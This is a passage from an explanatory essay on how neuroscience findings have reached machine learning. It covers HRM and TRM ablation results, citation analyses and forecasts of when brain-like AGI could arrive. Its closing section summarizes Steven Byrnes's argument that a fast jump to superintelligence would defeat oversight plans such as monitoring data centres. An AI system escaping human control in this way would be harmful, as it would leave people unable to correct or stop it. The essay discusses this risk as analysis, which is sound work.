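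Only three of the 13 findings took 13 years or less, and all three are recent. If speed were unrelated to date, that would happen by chance about one time in 14. By a standard formula, a study needs about 65 finished cases, from two groups of similar size, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of speed, and this list has only nine finished cases. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but receptive fields and the threshold unit share the working date of 1989, and rectification and divisive normalization share 2009.

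A larger sample would not remove the bias in how cases get onto the list. People remember grid cells and the fly circuit partly because someone turned them into an algorithm. Nobody keeps a list of the findings from 2005 to 2013 that engineers ignored. Adding six such findings, each with a wait of more than 13 years, would raise the share still waiting after 13 years from 44% to 74%. A fair test would start with findings chosen without regard to AI, such as the most-cited neuroscience papers of each decade, and follow every one.

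The result also depends on what counts as a working system. If mazes, games and test collections do not count as practical tasks, all three recent successes become unfinished cases, and there is no longer evidence that the delay has been getting shorter.

### Quick publication and lasting use

It is too early to judge from wide use whether the delay has shortened. Of the older findings that became standard, divisive normalization was the fastest, and it took 30 years. At that speed, grid cells, discovered in 2005, would not become standard until 2035, so their absence from leading systems doesn't mean that adoption has slowed.

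Publishing and testing a brain-inspired model has probably become faster, since researchers can now download code and rent GPUs. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, shows how quickly researchers can publish such a model and others can test it. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases the design on three principles: the brain has higher and lower areas, these work at different speeds, and signals run back and forth between them. The lag is 11 years if counted from 2014, when John Murray and colleagues reported that activity changes more slowly in higher areas of the monkey cortex.

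HRM has a fast module, L, and a slow module, H. In its standard setting, L updates its state twice for each update of H:

L ← f(L + H + input), twice, then H ← g(H + L)

The model goes through this cycle twice and reads an answer from H. An outer loop repeats this procedure up to 16 times, starting each pass from the state where the last one ended. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass.

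HRM has 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples per benchmark. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a program must work out the rule that changes one colored grid into another. Wang and colleagues reported that some much larger language models scored lower. Leading systems have since passed all the scores given here, which are useful only for comparing designs.

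Wang and colleagues also compared the trained HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions the activity varies in. The measure was 2.98 times higher in HRM's high-level module than in its low-level module, and about 2.25 times higher in high areas of the mouse cortex than in low ones. An untrained copy of HRM showed no such difference between its modules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational, so it doesn't show that the hierarchy helps the model solve puzzles.

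### Removing the hierarchy

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested that directly two months later. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. Even that gap may not come from the hierarchy, because HRM used more compute.

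The outer loop, which lets the model revise its answer, mattered much more. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Wang and colleagues also gave a biological argument for this loop, linking repeated correction to brain rhythms that control when learning happens. But ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, a design engineers published in 2018.

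Two months later, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reported a similar test in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed H and doubled the number of layers in L. The simpler model did as well or slightly better, and a run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

The same month, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), whose design no longer relies on the biological argument. One small network updates both a draft answer and a set of working notes, revising the notes six times and then the answer once. TRM has at most 7 million weights, but it solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. It also scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists *Less is More* as the winner of the 2025 paper award.

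Much of TRM's improvement came from making the learning rule less brain-like. HRM sends the error back through only the last two of its six steps, partly because a brain is unlikely to store a complete record of its earlier states. In TRM, Jolicoeur-Martineau sent the error back through a full cycle of seven steps. When TRM used HRM's method instead, it solved only 56.5% of the Sudoku puzzles.

| Part of HRM | Argument from the brain | Result of later tests |
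| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate fast and slow modules | Brain areas work at different speeds | Small benefit or none |
| Error sent back through only the last steps | Brains are unlikely to store a full history | Much worse than a full cycle in TRM |
| Correction after every pass | Rhythms control when learning happens | Large benefit |
| Learned decision to stop | People switch between quick and careful thinking | A few points at most |

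### Did the two speeds help after all?

Different speeds may still be useful despite these tests. TRM updates its notes six times for each update to its answer, so it still has a fast part and a slow part. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the notes and the answer into a single state, accuracy on the Sudoku puzzles fell to 71.9%.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to use a single state without this loss. Each number s in the state changes at its own rate a:

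s ← (1 − a)s + a × (new output of the network)

A number with a = 1 keeps only the latest output. One with a = 1/49, the slowest rate, averages over many steps, so an output from 30 steps ago still has 54% of the weight of the newest. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers. With the same data and compute, it did 3.8 points better than TRM on the Sudoku puzzles.

Glass and colleagues attribute the benefit to a slow path to the answer, which makes memorizing harder. In their own runs, a plain single-state model solved over 99% of its training puzzles but at most about 57% of new ones. If they are right, the separation of speeds that Wang and colleagues took from the brain is useful because it limits memorizing, not because it separates abstract planning from detailed work. Engineers also already had the idea of using different speeds, since a 2014 network, the Clockwork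 RNN, updated groups of units at different rates.

Adding more levels has not helped so far. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) added a level between the fast and slow ones in HRM, TRM and a third model, and found no consistent advantage. But the training budget was so small that every version solved almost no puzzles completely, so an extra level might still help.

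Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM can also fail on a Sudoku puzzle with just one empty cell, which one would not expect from a system that reasons as people do. They suggest that it is guessing, because it can reach a correct answer and then move away from it.

In May 2026 Sapient released a version of the design for language, which *HRM-Text* (2026) presents as evidence that training can be much cheaper. According to The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch* (2026), the model has one billion weights and was trained on 40 billion tokens of instructions and responses. The loops made training on language unstable, so the company added a new kind of normalization and used short loops at the start of training. *LoopVL* (2026), a project on images and language, used the released code and data to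 train its own model. No leading AI company has said that it uses the design.

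## Has machine learning depended on neuroscience?

Machine learning depended on neuroscience for its starting point, but probably not for most of what came later. The first artificial networks were models of nerve cells, and nobody is known to have invented them for any other purpose. Most of the useful methods since then came from mathematics, engineering or trial and error. The slow arrival of a neuroscience finding delayed engineers only if they could not get the same idea elsewhere.

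Many researchers think that engineers did need the brain and still do.

### The size of the search

Hassabis and colleagues argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work. The brain is one design that does, so engineers can study it to learn where to look.

How much this helps depends on how rare working designs are. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible designs are brain-like, and engineers test designs in random order until one works.

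| Designs that work | Average tries among all designs | Average tries among brain-like designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, which is brain-like | 500,000 | 500 |
| 1,000, one of them brain-like | 1,000 | 500 |

Knowledge of the brain shortens the search by a factor of 1,000 in the first case but only halves it in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to general intelligence. Photograph recognition seems closer to the second, since convolutional networks and vision transformers both do it well. The example also assumes that engineers can tell which designs are brain-like in the ways that matter.

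Hassabis and colleagues concede that engineers have rarely been able to copy a complete solution from the brain. They think neuroscience has more often raised useful questions and provided first leads. Memory for single events is an example. In 2007 Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued that an animal in an unfamiliar place does better by repeating actions that were rewarded before than by slowly learning values, and that the hippocampus could store the necessary memories. In 2016 Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind built a game-playing program on this principle. For each action in each situation, it stores the highest total reward that has followed. In a new situation, it averages each action's totals from the most similar stored situations and picks the action with the highest average. At first it learned much faster than DeepMind's earlier Atari program, but the method has not become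 standard.

### What animals can do and machines cannot

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI. They point out that no machine can build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass if its dam building were indistinguishable from a real beaver's. Perception and movement evolved over more than 500 million years, and abstract thought appeared only very recently. They infer that matching an animal's abilities is most of the work of building a general intelligence, and neuroscientists have plenty of data on rats, mice and monkeys to help with this work.

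They also compare energy use. Training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. In response to a similar comparison, Arbib (2025) suggests in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* that energy use per person may be the real issue, because an AI service has many millions of users. Divided among ten million people, GPT-3's training comes to 100 watt-hours each, which a brain uses in five hours. Answering their questions takes additional energy.

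The gaps have not closed since 2023. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of an August 2025 US National Science Foundation workshop, lists similar gaps: acting in the physical world, learning that doesn't produce brittle systems, and using less energy and data.

But a gap in ability doesn't show that machines need neuroscience to close it. Machines once couldn't hold a conversation either. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a language model at the same time. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Machines learned to converse before they could build nests, so at least this ability did not require matching an animal first.

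A common objection to Zador and colleagues is that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They answer that aviation pioneers did, and that planes don't have to do what birds do. In their view, an engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch should watch birds closely. Drones give each side some support. In 2021 Antonio Loquercio and colleagues flew four-rotor drones through forests at up to 40 kilometers per hour, using propellers and a trained neural network. That same year, William Roderick and colleagues got a drone to perch on branches by giving it legs modeled on a peregrine falcon's.

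Zador and colleagues suggest that the decades between Hubel and Wiesel's work and modern convolutional networks may reflect a shortage of people trained in both neuroscience and machine learning. Such a shortage could help explain the 18 years before Fukushima's model, but it explains the next 32 years poorly, because Fukushima had already built the biology into a computer model.

The article's 27 signatories include LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the main inventors of deep learning, so their testimony carries weight. But the article is also an appeal for funding, which gives the signatories a reason to emphasize past successes.

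### Can engineers read principles off recordings?

AI researchers usually say they want the brain's computational principles, not its anatomical details. Gershman doubts that brain recordings can reveal those principles by themselves, because people find structure in data only if they already know what kind of structure to look for. Ideas about what to look for have often come from outside biology. Claude Shannon's information theory led to theories of how the senses encode signals efficiently. Statistical mechanics, a branch of physics, led to models of memory, and statistical decision theory led to models of how the brain weighs evidence before a choice.

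Defenders of neuroscience can answer that inspiration is always loose, since nobody would copy every detail. Gershman agrees but thinks this makes the claim of inspiration nearly empty. In his view, choosing which details to copy requires a computational theory.

Gershman's argument is weaker than it seems, because even if recordings are useless without a theory, people may never think of the theory without the recordings. Hubel and Wiesel arrived at their hierarchy because they had measured both simple and complex cells, and they needed no mathematics from engineering. The argument is stronger against the hope that ever larger recordings will reveal the brain's algorithms by themselves.

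### The brain as a check on algorithms

Hassabis and Gershman agree that neuroscience has a more modest use in testing algorithms that engineers already have. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses a known algorithm, Hassabis and colleagues count this as strong support for making it part of a general intelligence, and as a reason to keep working on it when its results disappoint. Gershman calls such agreement between the brain and engineered algorithms convergence. He finds it a more plausible guide than inspiration, but says it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm.

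The value of checking whether an algorithm is found in the brain depends on how often the check gives a false match. Suppose one in five promising algorithms belongs in a general intelligence, and neuroscientists report finding 60% of those in the brain. If they also report finding 20% of the other algorithms, a match raises an algorithm's chance of belonging from 20% to 43%. If they report finding half of the others, a match raises it only to 23%.

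Neuroscientists often look for algorithms they learned about from AI, so there is a serious risk of false matches. Gershman notes that even recent models of the visual cortex predict its activity only slightly better than an untrained network does. Predicting that activity is therefore weak evidence that a model works like the brain. He also warns against turning similarity to the brain into a single score, which engineers could raise without learning anything about intelligence.

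When neuroscience is used only to check a machine learning method, engineers can develop the method without waiting for the finding. Tesauro, for instance, did not need the dopamine recordings to build his backgammon program.

### The transformer

The leading language models of 2026 are mostly transformers, and their design owes little to neuroscience. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes how far they depart from the brain. In the mid-2010s, recurrent networks seemed the most promising approach to speech and language. They carry an internal state from one step to the next, roughly as the brain does. The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, has no such state. It takes in all the words at once, each tagged with its position. When it writes, it adds each new word to the text and uses the longer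 text as input for the next, so the text serves as its working memory. It also doesn't track the passage of time, so a chatbot can't wait ten seconds before answering unless it runs outside code.

The step called attention is especially unlike a neuron. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights that stay fixed after training. Attention multiplies one set of activities by another. In "The cat slept because it was tired," the network might compute the numbers (2, 0) for "it", (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "slept". Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives "cat" a score of 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and "slept" a score of 0. A standard formula turns the scores into shares:

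share of "cat" = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88

If these were the only two words available, "it" would take 88% of its information from "cat". Every number multiplied to get the score depends on the sentence, and according to the essay in The Transmitter, this kind of multiplication is awkward for neurons to do.

Dzmitry Bahdanau introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, with Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio. Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain loosely inspired the networks that use this mechanism, but Bahdanau remembers a different source. In an email that Karpathy published in 2024, he recalled that the idea came from translation exercises at school, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing. By Bahdanau's account, the idea came from everyday experience, although Bengio may have had the brain in mind.

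Transformers still use older ideas from neuroscience. They store what they learn in the strengths of connections, and they have layers of ordinary units between the attention steps. Some developers are also returning to recurrent designs, partly because transformers use so much energy. But many of these designs rely on operations that are easy for a digital computer and have no clear counterpart in the brain. David Sussillo, who signed the 2023 appeal, describes how the two fields have grown apart in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026).

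Hassabis and Zador both say that exchange between neuroscience and AI has become less common, yet AI has improved very quickly in the same period. This is some evidence against the view that AI depends on neuroscience. AI could have been relying on old ideas from neuroscience that will run out, but there is no clear sign of this so far.

### What citation counts show

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers and their references, to measure AI research's links to other fields from 1950 onward. Early AI papers had strong links to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. *evolution of AI*, a project page for the study, also reports a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". This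 is only indirect evidence about neuroscience, since AI research could rely less on psychology without relying less on neuroscience.

A newer citation analysis in The Transmitter, *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), found that the connection between the two fields is real and growing, though The Transmitter also describes it as "narrow and tool-heavy". A published reply emphasizes that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising.

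The share of AI papers that cite neuroscience can shrink while the number grows. For example, if 50 of 1,000 AI papers cite neuroscience in one year and 1,000 of 100,000 do so decades later, the share has fallen from 5% to 1%, but the number has grown twentyfold. The share is better evidence of whether the field as a whole depends on neuroscience, while the number is better evidence of whether a new finding is likely to reach an engineer who could use it.

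Even AI research within neuroscience can shift away from citing neuroscience. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) found that computer science, physics and statistics strongly influenced this research, while the neuroscience disciplines that had shaped it since the 1970s had become less influential.

Citation counts can miss influence. Once an idea is common knowledge, people stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Hardly anyone who trains a transformer cites McCulloch and Pitts for the idea of a network of simple units. Leading AI companies have also become more secretive about their methods, and a count can't include what they borrow without publishing it. Frank reports in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that companies have overtaken universities as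 the central hubs of AI research.

Citation counts can also exaggerate influence. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of a digital computer had only one citation, to McCulloch and Pitts, and The Transmitter notes that an entire chapter discussed whether the machine was brain-like enough. Judged by citations alone, the modern computer came entirely from neuroscience. Von Neumann borrowed their model neuron to describe his circuits, but he was writing about a machine that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were already planning. DeepMind's belated citation of the hippocampus for its replay method overstates neuroscience's influence in the same way, but on a smaller scale.

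Another reply in The Transmitter suggests tracking the people who carried ideas between the fields. This would reveal influence that was never cited. It could also overstate neuroscience's contribution, because someone trained in neuroscience may still get an idea from calculus, as happened with backpropagation.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues define it as every field that studies the brain or the behavior it produces, including psychology. Under that definition, experiments on conditioning make reinforcement learning a clear success for neuroscience, but it isn't one if neuroscience covers only measurements of the nervous system.

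People who agree on the definition can still credit different sources. Hassabis and colleagues say that AI got the idea of a memory that can be searched by its content from neuroscience, and cite John Hopfield's 1982 network. Gershman lists networks of this type among the ideas that came to biology from physics. Both descriptions are accurate, because Hopfield was a physicist who modeled neurons with the mathematics of magnets.

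Dropout has at least three reputed origins. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the irregular firing of neurons, while the essay in The Transmitter traces it to synapses that fail to transmit. When Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described the method in 2014, they said a theory about the role of sex in evolution had motivated it. Such stories are easy to produce after a method works, and all three origins count as inspiration if the term is defined loosely.

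The more important disagreement is about how machine learning would have developed without neuroscience. Hassabis and Zador mostly show that a finding came before a method and that the method's inventors knew about the finding. Gershman asks what the finding added. Several groups invented backpropagation independently, and engineers had used convolutions and temporal differences before anyone tied them to a theory of the brain or of animal learning. The claim that machine learning depended on neuroscience is strongest for the network of simple units, because it has no comparable record of independent invention.

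The case that Zador and colleagues make will be much weaker if robots match animals at moving and handling objects after training on more data, with nothing taken from the brain's motor circuits. Gershman would have reason to reconsider if engineers take a mechanism from recordings that no existing theory predicted, and an ablation then shows that it improves a leading system. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model did not meet this standard, because most of its gains came from a loop that engineers already had.

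A fairer test would start before anyone knows the outcome. Neuroscientists could publish a list of the mechanisms they expect AI to need. Ten years later, historians could check which ones engineers had adopted from the list, which they had reinvented without reading it, and which they had done without.

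## What do the delays imply for when brain-like AGI could arrive?

When brain-like AGI could arrive depends most on whether neuroscientists have already published the facts it would need, so the delays alone cannot give a date. If those facts are published and someone has recognized which ones they are, powerful systems could follow within a few years. If they are published but nobody has recognized them, past cases suggest a wait of a decade or two. If the facts are still undiscovered, past delays are of little use for estimating the date, because every delay starts from a discovery.

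### Discovery, recognition and engineering

The wait has three parts. Discovery ends when the last necessary fact about the brain is published. Recognition ends when someone has identified the facts that matter and written them as an algorithm. Engineering ends when the algorithm has been turned into a system that works at full scale. For visual receptive fields, discovery ended in 1962 and recognition in 1980. Engineering took until 1989 for handwritten digits and until 2012 for photographs.

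Discovery is the bottleneck when an algorithm depends on details that nobody could guess. The brain's innate teaching signals may depend on such details, because evolution fitted them to the life of each species. Adam Marblestone, who finds Byrnes's theory of these signals promising, writes in Asterisk that testing it without a more unified map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He thinks the work would require large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and would probably take more than a few years to produce results.

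Neuroscience discovery doesn't limit progress toward brain-like AGI when engineers can work out the algorithm themselves, as they did with backpropagation, or when the necessary facts have been published but nobody has put them together.

It is unclear what is delaying a working theory of the cortex. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. A correct and complete theory would run on a computer and do what the cortex does, but so far there are only toy simulations. Theorists may lack the measurement needed to identify the right theory, or the right theory may already be published but nobody has tested it in a large enough system.

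Byrnes expects the published literature to help greatly once someone understands the brain in outline. He describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on the brain's details, which engineers could consult when they got stuck. For now, the size of that literature makes important findings slow to recognize. Someone reading ten papers a day would need 27 years to get through it all, without knowing which papers mattered.

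### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes instead divides the work by part of the brain. In his January 2026 revision of *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the tasks are to understand the parts that learn, understand the innate parts, and build the system. The first two tasks each involve both discovery and recognition.

He sees no good reason to rule out success on the learning parts within 5 years or 20, but says it could also take 100. He thinks it could happen soon because a learning algorithm is much simpler than what it learns. For example, many programmers can train an image network, though none could explain what all its weights do. He also argues that the brain's algorithm must rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and things are made of other things. People used this algorithm to invent quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with the problems their ancestors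 faced, and he doubts that a collection of special-purpose tricks could have done that.

This argument's weakness is that a simple algorithm may be hard to find. Byrnes accepts this, and compares the search to finding mathematical proofs that look elegant afterward but took a lot of work to discover.

Byrnes thinks the innate parts might take very little time, because an AGI would need only a few of them. He suggests a drive to explore, a drive to pay attention to people and their speech, and some signals that help to set up the learning parts. Machine learning already has novelty bonuses to encourage exploration, and software that detects speech is easy to get. Most human instincts would not be on the list. He points out that some sociopaths understand the world well and carry out elaborate plans, so general intelligence does not seem to require ordinary sympathy or guilt. He writes that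 a competent researcher might get the innate parts right in a couple of tries, or the job might be extremely hard.

Building the system would then take "only a couple years". His overall guess is 5 to 25 years, or 2031 to 2051 counting from January 2026, though he adds that it could be more or less. The range is a judgment, not a sum of the parts, since 100 years for the learning parts alone would far exceed it.

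Two other researchers with their own plans for AGI have given comparable figures. LeCun, who published a research plan in 2022, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Sutton, also in 2024, gave a 25% chance that people would understand intelligence by 2030. Both men were partly describing goals, and Sutton's estimate was for understanding intelligence, not building it.

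### How long would the last part take?

Byrnes has estimated the length of the last part several times, and his estimates seem to get shorter. Much of the difference comes from measuring from different starting points.

| Year of estimate | Clock starts when | Clock stops at | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Researchers understand the learning algorithm | Widely used, industrial-scale systems | Plausibly under 10 |
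| 2025 | The approach first does something impressive | Superintelligence | 0 to 2 |
| 2026 | The complete algorithm is known | AGI | About 2 |

Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes used "plausibly" to mean a probability above roughly 25%.

*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* based its 2021 estimate on a historical comparison. GPT-2, a language model with over a billion weights, came seven years after the ImageNet result of 2012. In that time engineers built the software, specialized chips and trained workforce that deep learning needed. Byrnes expected much of this to carry over to a new kind of algorithm, so he shortened the seven years to between three and six.

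He also checked whether training would take too long. He started from an estimate that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain does about 10²⁴ calculations by age 30. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ calculations in 14 days. At that speed, 10²⁴ calculations would take 140 days and cost about $10 million at 2019 prices.

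Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting report supplied the figure of 10²⁴, gave this approach a weight of only 5% and assumed that a computer would need around 1,000 times as many calculations as a brain. Byrnes replied that this factor of 1,000 counts human inefficiency twice, since the estimate of 10¹⁵ already translates neurons into computer operations. He expects a computer to need fewer calculations than the brain because it can run the algorithm without imitating each neuron. For instance, one line of code for a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

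This disagreement matters less than it once did. Cotra's factor would raise the requirement to 10²⁷ calculations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated that training Grok 4 in 2025 took about half that many, so a few companies could afford the training even with Cotra's factor. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups could afford it.

### Byrnes and George

Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked on brain-inspired AI since co-founding Numenta in 2005. He and Byrnes agree on most technical questions. Both expect AGI to come from something like the cortex's learning algorithm rather than from large language models. George compares those models to the airships of the early 1900s, which were far ahead of the Wright brothers' airplane for a while.

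George and Byrnes draw opposite conclusions. George wants to find the algorithm and use it to build tools that serve people. He expects AI to develop gradually enough for society to notice problems and adapt. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to give brain-like AGI safe motives before anyone finds the algorithm.

Byrnes accepts that development will be gradual but doubts that anyone will be watching, because a brain-like system that does less than a language model will attract little attention or money. Society can adapt only if there is time between the first obvious problems and the point where people could no longer regain control. He thinks there may be a couple of years between the two, or no time at all.

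He gives several reasons for such a short period. Companies could start using their existing chips, software and staff on a better algorithm almost immediately. An AI could read or watch videos 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Ten copies could talk to ten people for an hour, then combine what they had learned. He therefore thinks an AGI would need months of training, not years, to become as capable as a competent adult.

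His strongest reason is a comparison with language models, which become useful early because they imitate human text that already contains a great deal of knowledge. A brain-like system would have to build up that knowledge by itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to pass it. By analogy, most of the effort on brain-like AGI would come before the system did anything impressive.

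Past delays support George more than Byrnes. The perceptron, the convolutional network and temporal-difference learning all worked in limited ways for years before they became powerful, and anyone interested could watch them improve. But computers were slow for much of that time, and an algorithm discovered now would not have to wait for faster ones. Board games are also an imperfect guide, because a chess program can play millions of games against itself and get a clear result from each, whereas a scientist or the head of a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

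### Three scenarios

The calculation below is an illustration with assumed numbers, not a published forecast. It starts in 2026 and adds the parts of the wait:

arrival = year of the last necessary discovery + recognition delay + engineering time

If recognition has already happened, only the engineering remains, which would take 2 years by Byrnes's 2026 estimate or 6 by the upper end of his 2021 range. If it has not, recognition would add 10 to 20 years, based on the delays for divisive normalization (10 years) and visual receptive fields (18 years). If ample compute removes four-fifths of that delay, recognition would add 2 to 4 years instead.

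| Necessary facts | Recognition takes 10 to 20 years | Recognition takes 2 to 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published and recognized | 2028 to 2032 | 2028 to 2032 |
| Published by 2024, not recognized | 2036 to 2050 | 2028 to 2034 |
| Last one discovered in 2041 | 2053 to 2067 | 2045 to 2051 |

The date of the last discovery has the greatest effect. Moving it from 2024 to 2041 moves every result in the row by 17 years, and the last discovery could come much later than 2041. The speed of recognition changes the result by 8 to 16 years, and the speed of engineering by only 4. Byrnes's range of 2031 to 2051 contains all of the slow result for published facts and all of the fast result for undiscovered ones, so two people could share his forecast but disagree about whether the necessary facts have already been published.

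Nothing in public supports the first row. A group that had the algorithm might keep it secret, or might not know what it had.

The fast column is probably too optimistic. More compute lets researchers test ideas in larger systems, but it helps less with thinking of them, and missing ideas caused most of the 18-year wait in vision. By Byrnes's estimate, large companies have had enough compute to train a brain-like AGI since about 2019, and seven years later nobody has shown one. If he is right about the compute, something else is missing, and his view fits the slow column better.

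### Can past lags support a forecast?

The delays can support only a rough estimate of when brain-like AGI could arrive. The recognition delay of 10 to 20 years comes from two cases, and two other findings took longer to become models. The all-or-none threshold unit took 29 years, and the line-length effect behind predictive coding took 34. All four findings did eventually become models. Theorists have never used many other facts about the brain, and one of those may be necessary for brain-like AGI and could remain unused indefinitely.

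Each past case also concerns one component, such as a filter or a way of rescaling activity, whereas a whole system can't be built until its last necessary component has been recognized. If recognition takes anywhere from 0 to 20 years, with every length equally likely, one finding takes 10 years on average. If AGI needs five findings and the delays are independent, the last takes almost 17 years on average (20 × 5/6). The parts also have to work together, which none of the past cases tested. Byrnes would object that the cortex runs essentially one algorithm, so there may be only one large thing to recognize.

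The other main problem with the forecast is that it overestimates the wait by ignoring that engineers could also reinvent the algorithm without neuroscience. The date depends on whichever route succeeds first. If each route had a 3% chance of success per year, either one alone would take 33 years on average, but with both under way the first success would take about 17.

The estimate depends heavily on which precedent is used. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and seven years later hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Linnainmaa's thesis preceded the ImageNet result by 42 years, and the McCulloch-Pitts neuron preceded AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol by 73.

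As a precedent, language models mostly show how fast the last stage of development can go, once the algorithm is known. The transformer was a complete algorithm when it was published in 2017, and the work since then has been engineering and scaling, with many smaller improvements. That progress is weak evidence about how long it takes to find an unknown algorithm.

### What AI research agents could change

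AI research agents are programs, usually built on language models, that do multistep research or coding tasks with little supervision. They should speed up engineering the most, because it is mostly writing code and running tests that a computer can score. Recognition could also become faster, since an agent can read 100,000 papers and test many candidate algorithms. Discovery depends on experiments with living tissue, which software can only partly speed up.

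The published evidence is strongest for coding. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the industry, but Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. This is the company's own count, and the share of code written by AI does not measure how much faster research goes. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for the leading model by spring 2026. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

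Software tasks with a clear goal are a poor test of recognition, because recognition involves problems where nobody knows in advance what a correct answer looks like. An agent can check whether a candidate algorithm learns, but if the advantage appears only at large scale, a small test will reject the right one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that language models will help find the new algorithm only in the way that other research tools, such as search engines and programming libraries, do. He doubts they can keep building new concepts on earlier new ones, because their weights do not change as they work. He also notes that AI companies have put enormous effort into coding, so success there may not carry over to other tasks.

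His prediction is a guess about quickly changing systems, and he has said that language models can already do more than he would have expected. If agents did find the algorithm, past recognition delays would be of little use for forecasting.

Animal experiments have delays that no software can remove. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and the young need another six to eight weeks before they can breed, so combining two genetic changes in one animal takes months. Training a monkey on a difficult task can take a year or more. The MICrONS project, which mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, began in 2016 and published its main results in 2025. It already relied on AI to trace the cells, without which the map would have been impractical, but the researchers still had to record from a living mouse, cut its brain tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and photograph them all.

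The balance could shift if, to take a made-up example, agents made all thinking and coding ten times faster but left animal work and long computer runs unchanged.

| Part | Years before | Of which agents cannot speed up | Years after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | 10 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Recognition | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Engineering | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Total | 23 | 9 | 10.4 |

A tenfold improvement in thinking and coding makes the whole process only about twice as fast, and discovery's share of the wait grows from 43% to 70%. Agents could cut discovery time further by finding answers in existing recordings or choosing better experiments, and laboratories could run more experiments in parallel. If the necessary facts are already published, no discovery time is needed and the total falls from 13 years to about 3.

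### The safety stake

A short last stage would hardly change the arrival date, but it would leave very little time between recognizing the algorithm and building a powerful system. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years in two years, and 60 could in principle do it in six months. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence after millions of person-years of research, most of it by AI systems.

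If he is right, several common safety plans would fail. Governments could not control the technology by watching large data centers, because training would not need them. Developers might reach superintelligence while still testing the system, so nobody would have years of public use to learn from. Weaker brain-like systems could not do much of the safety research. By the time they were capable enough to help, he argues, making them more powerful would be easier than making them safe.

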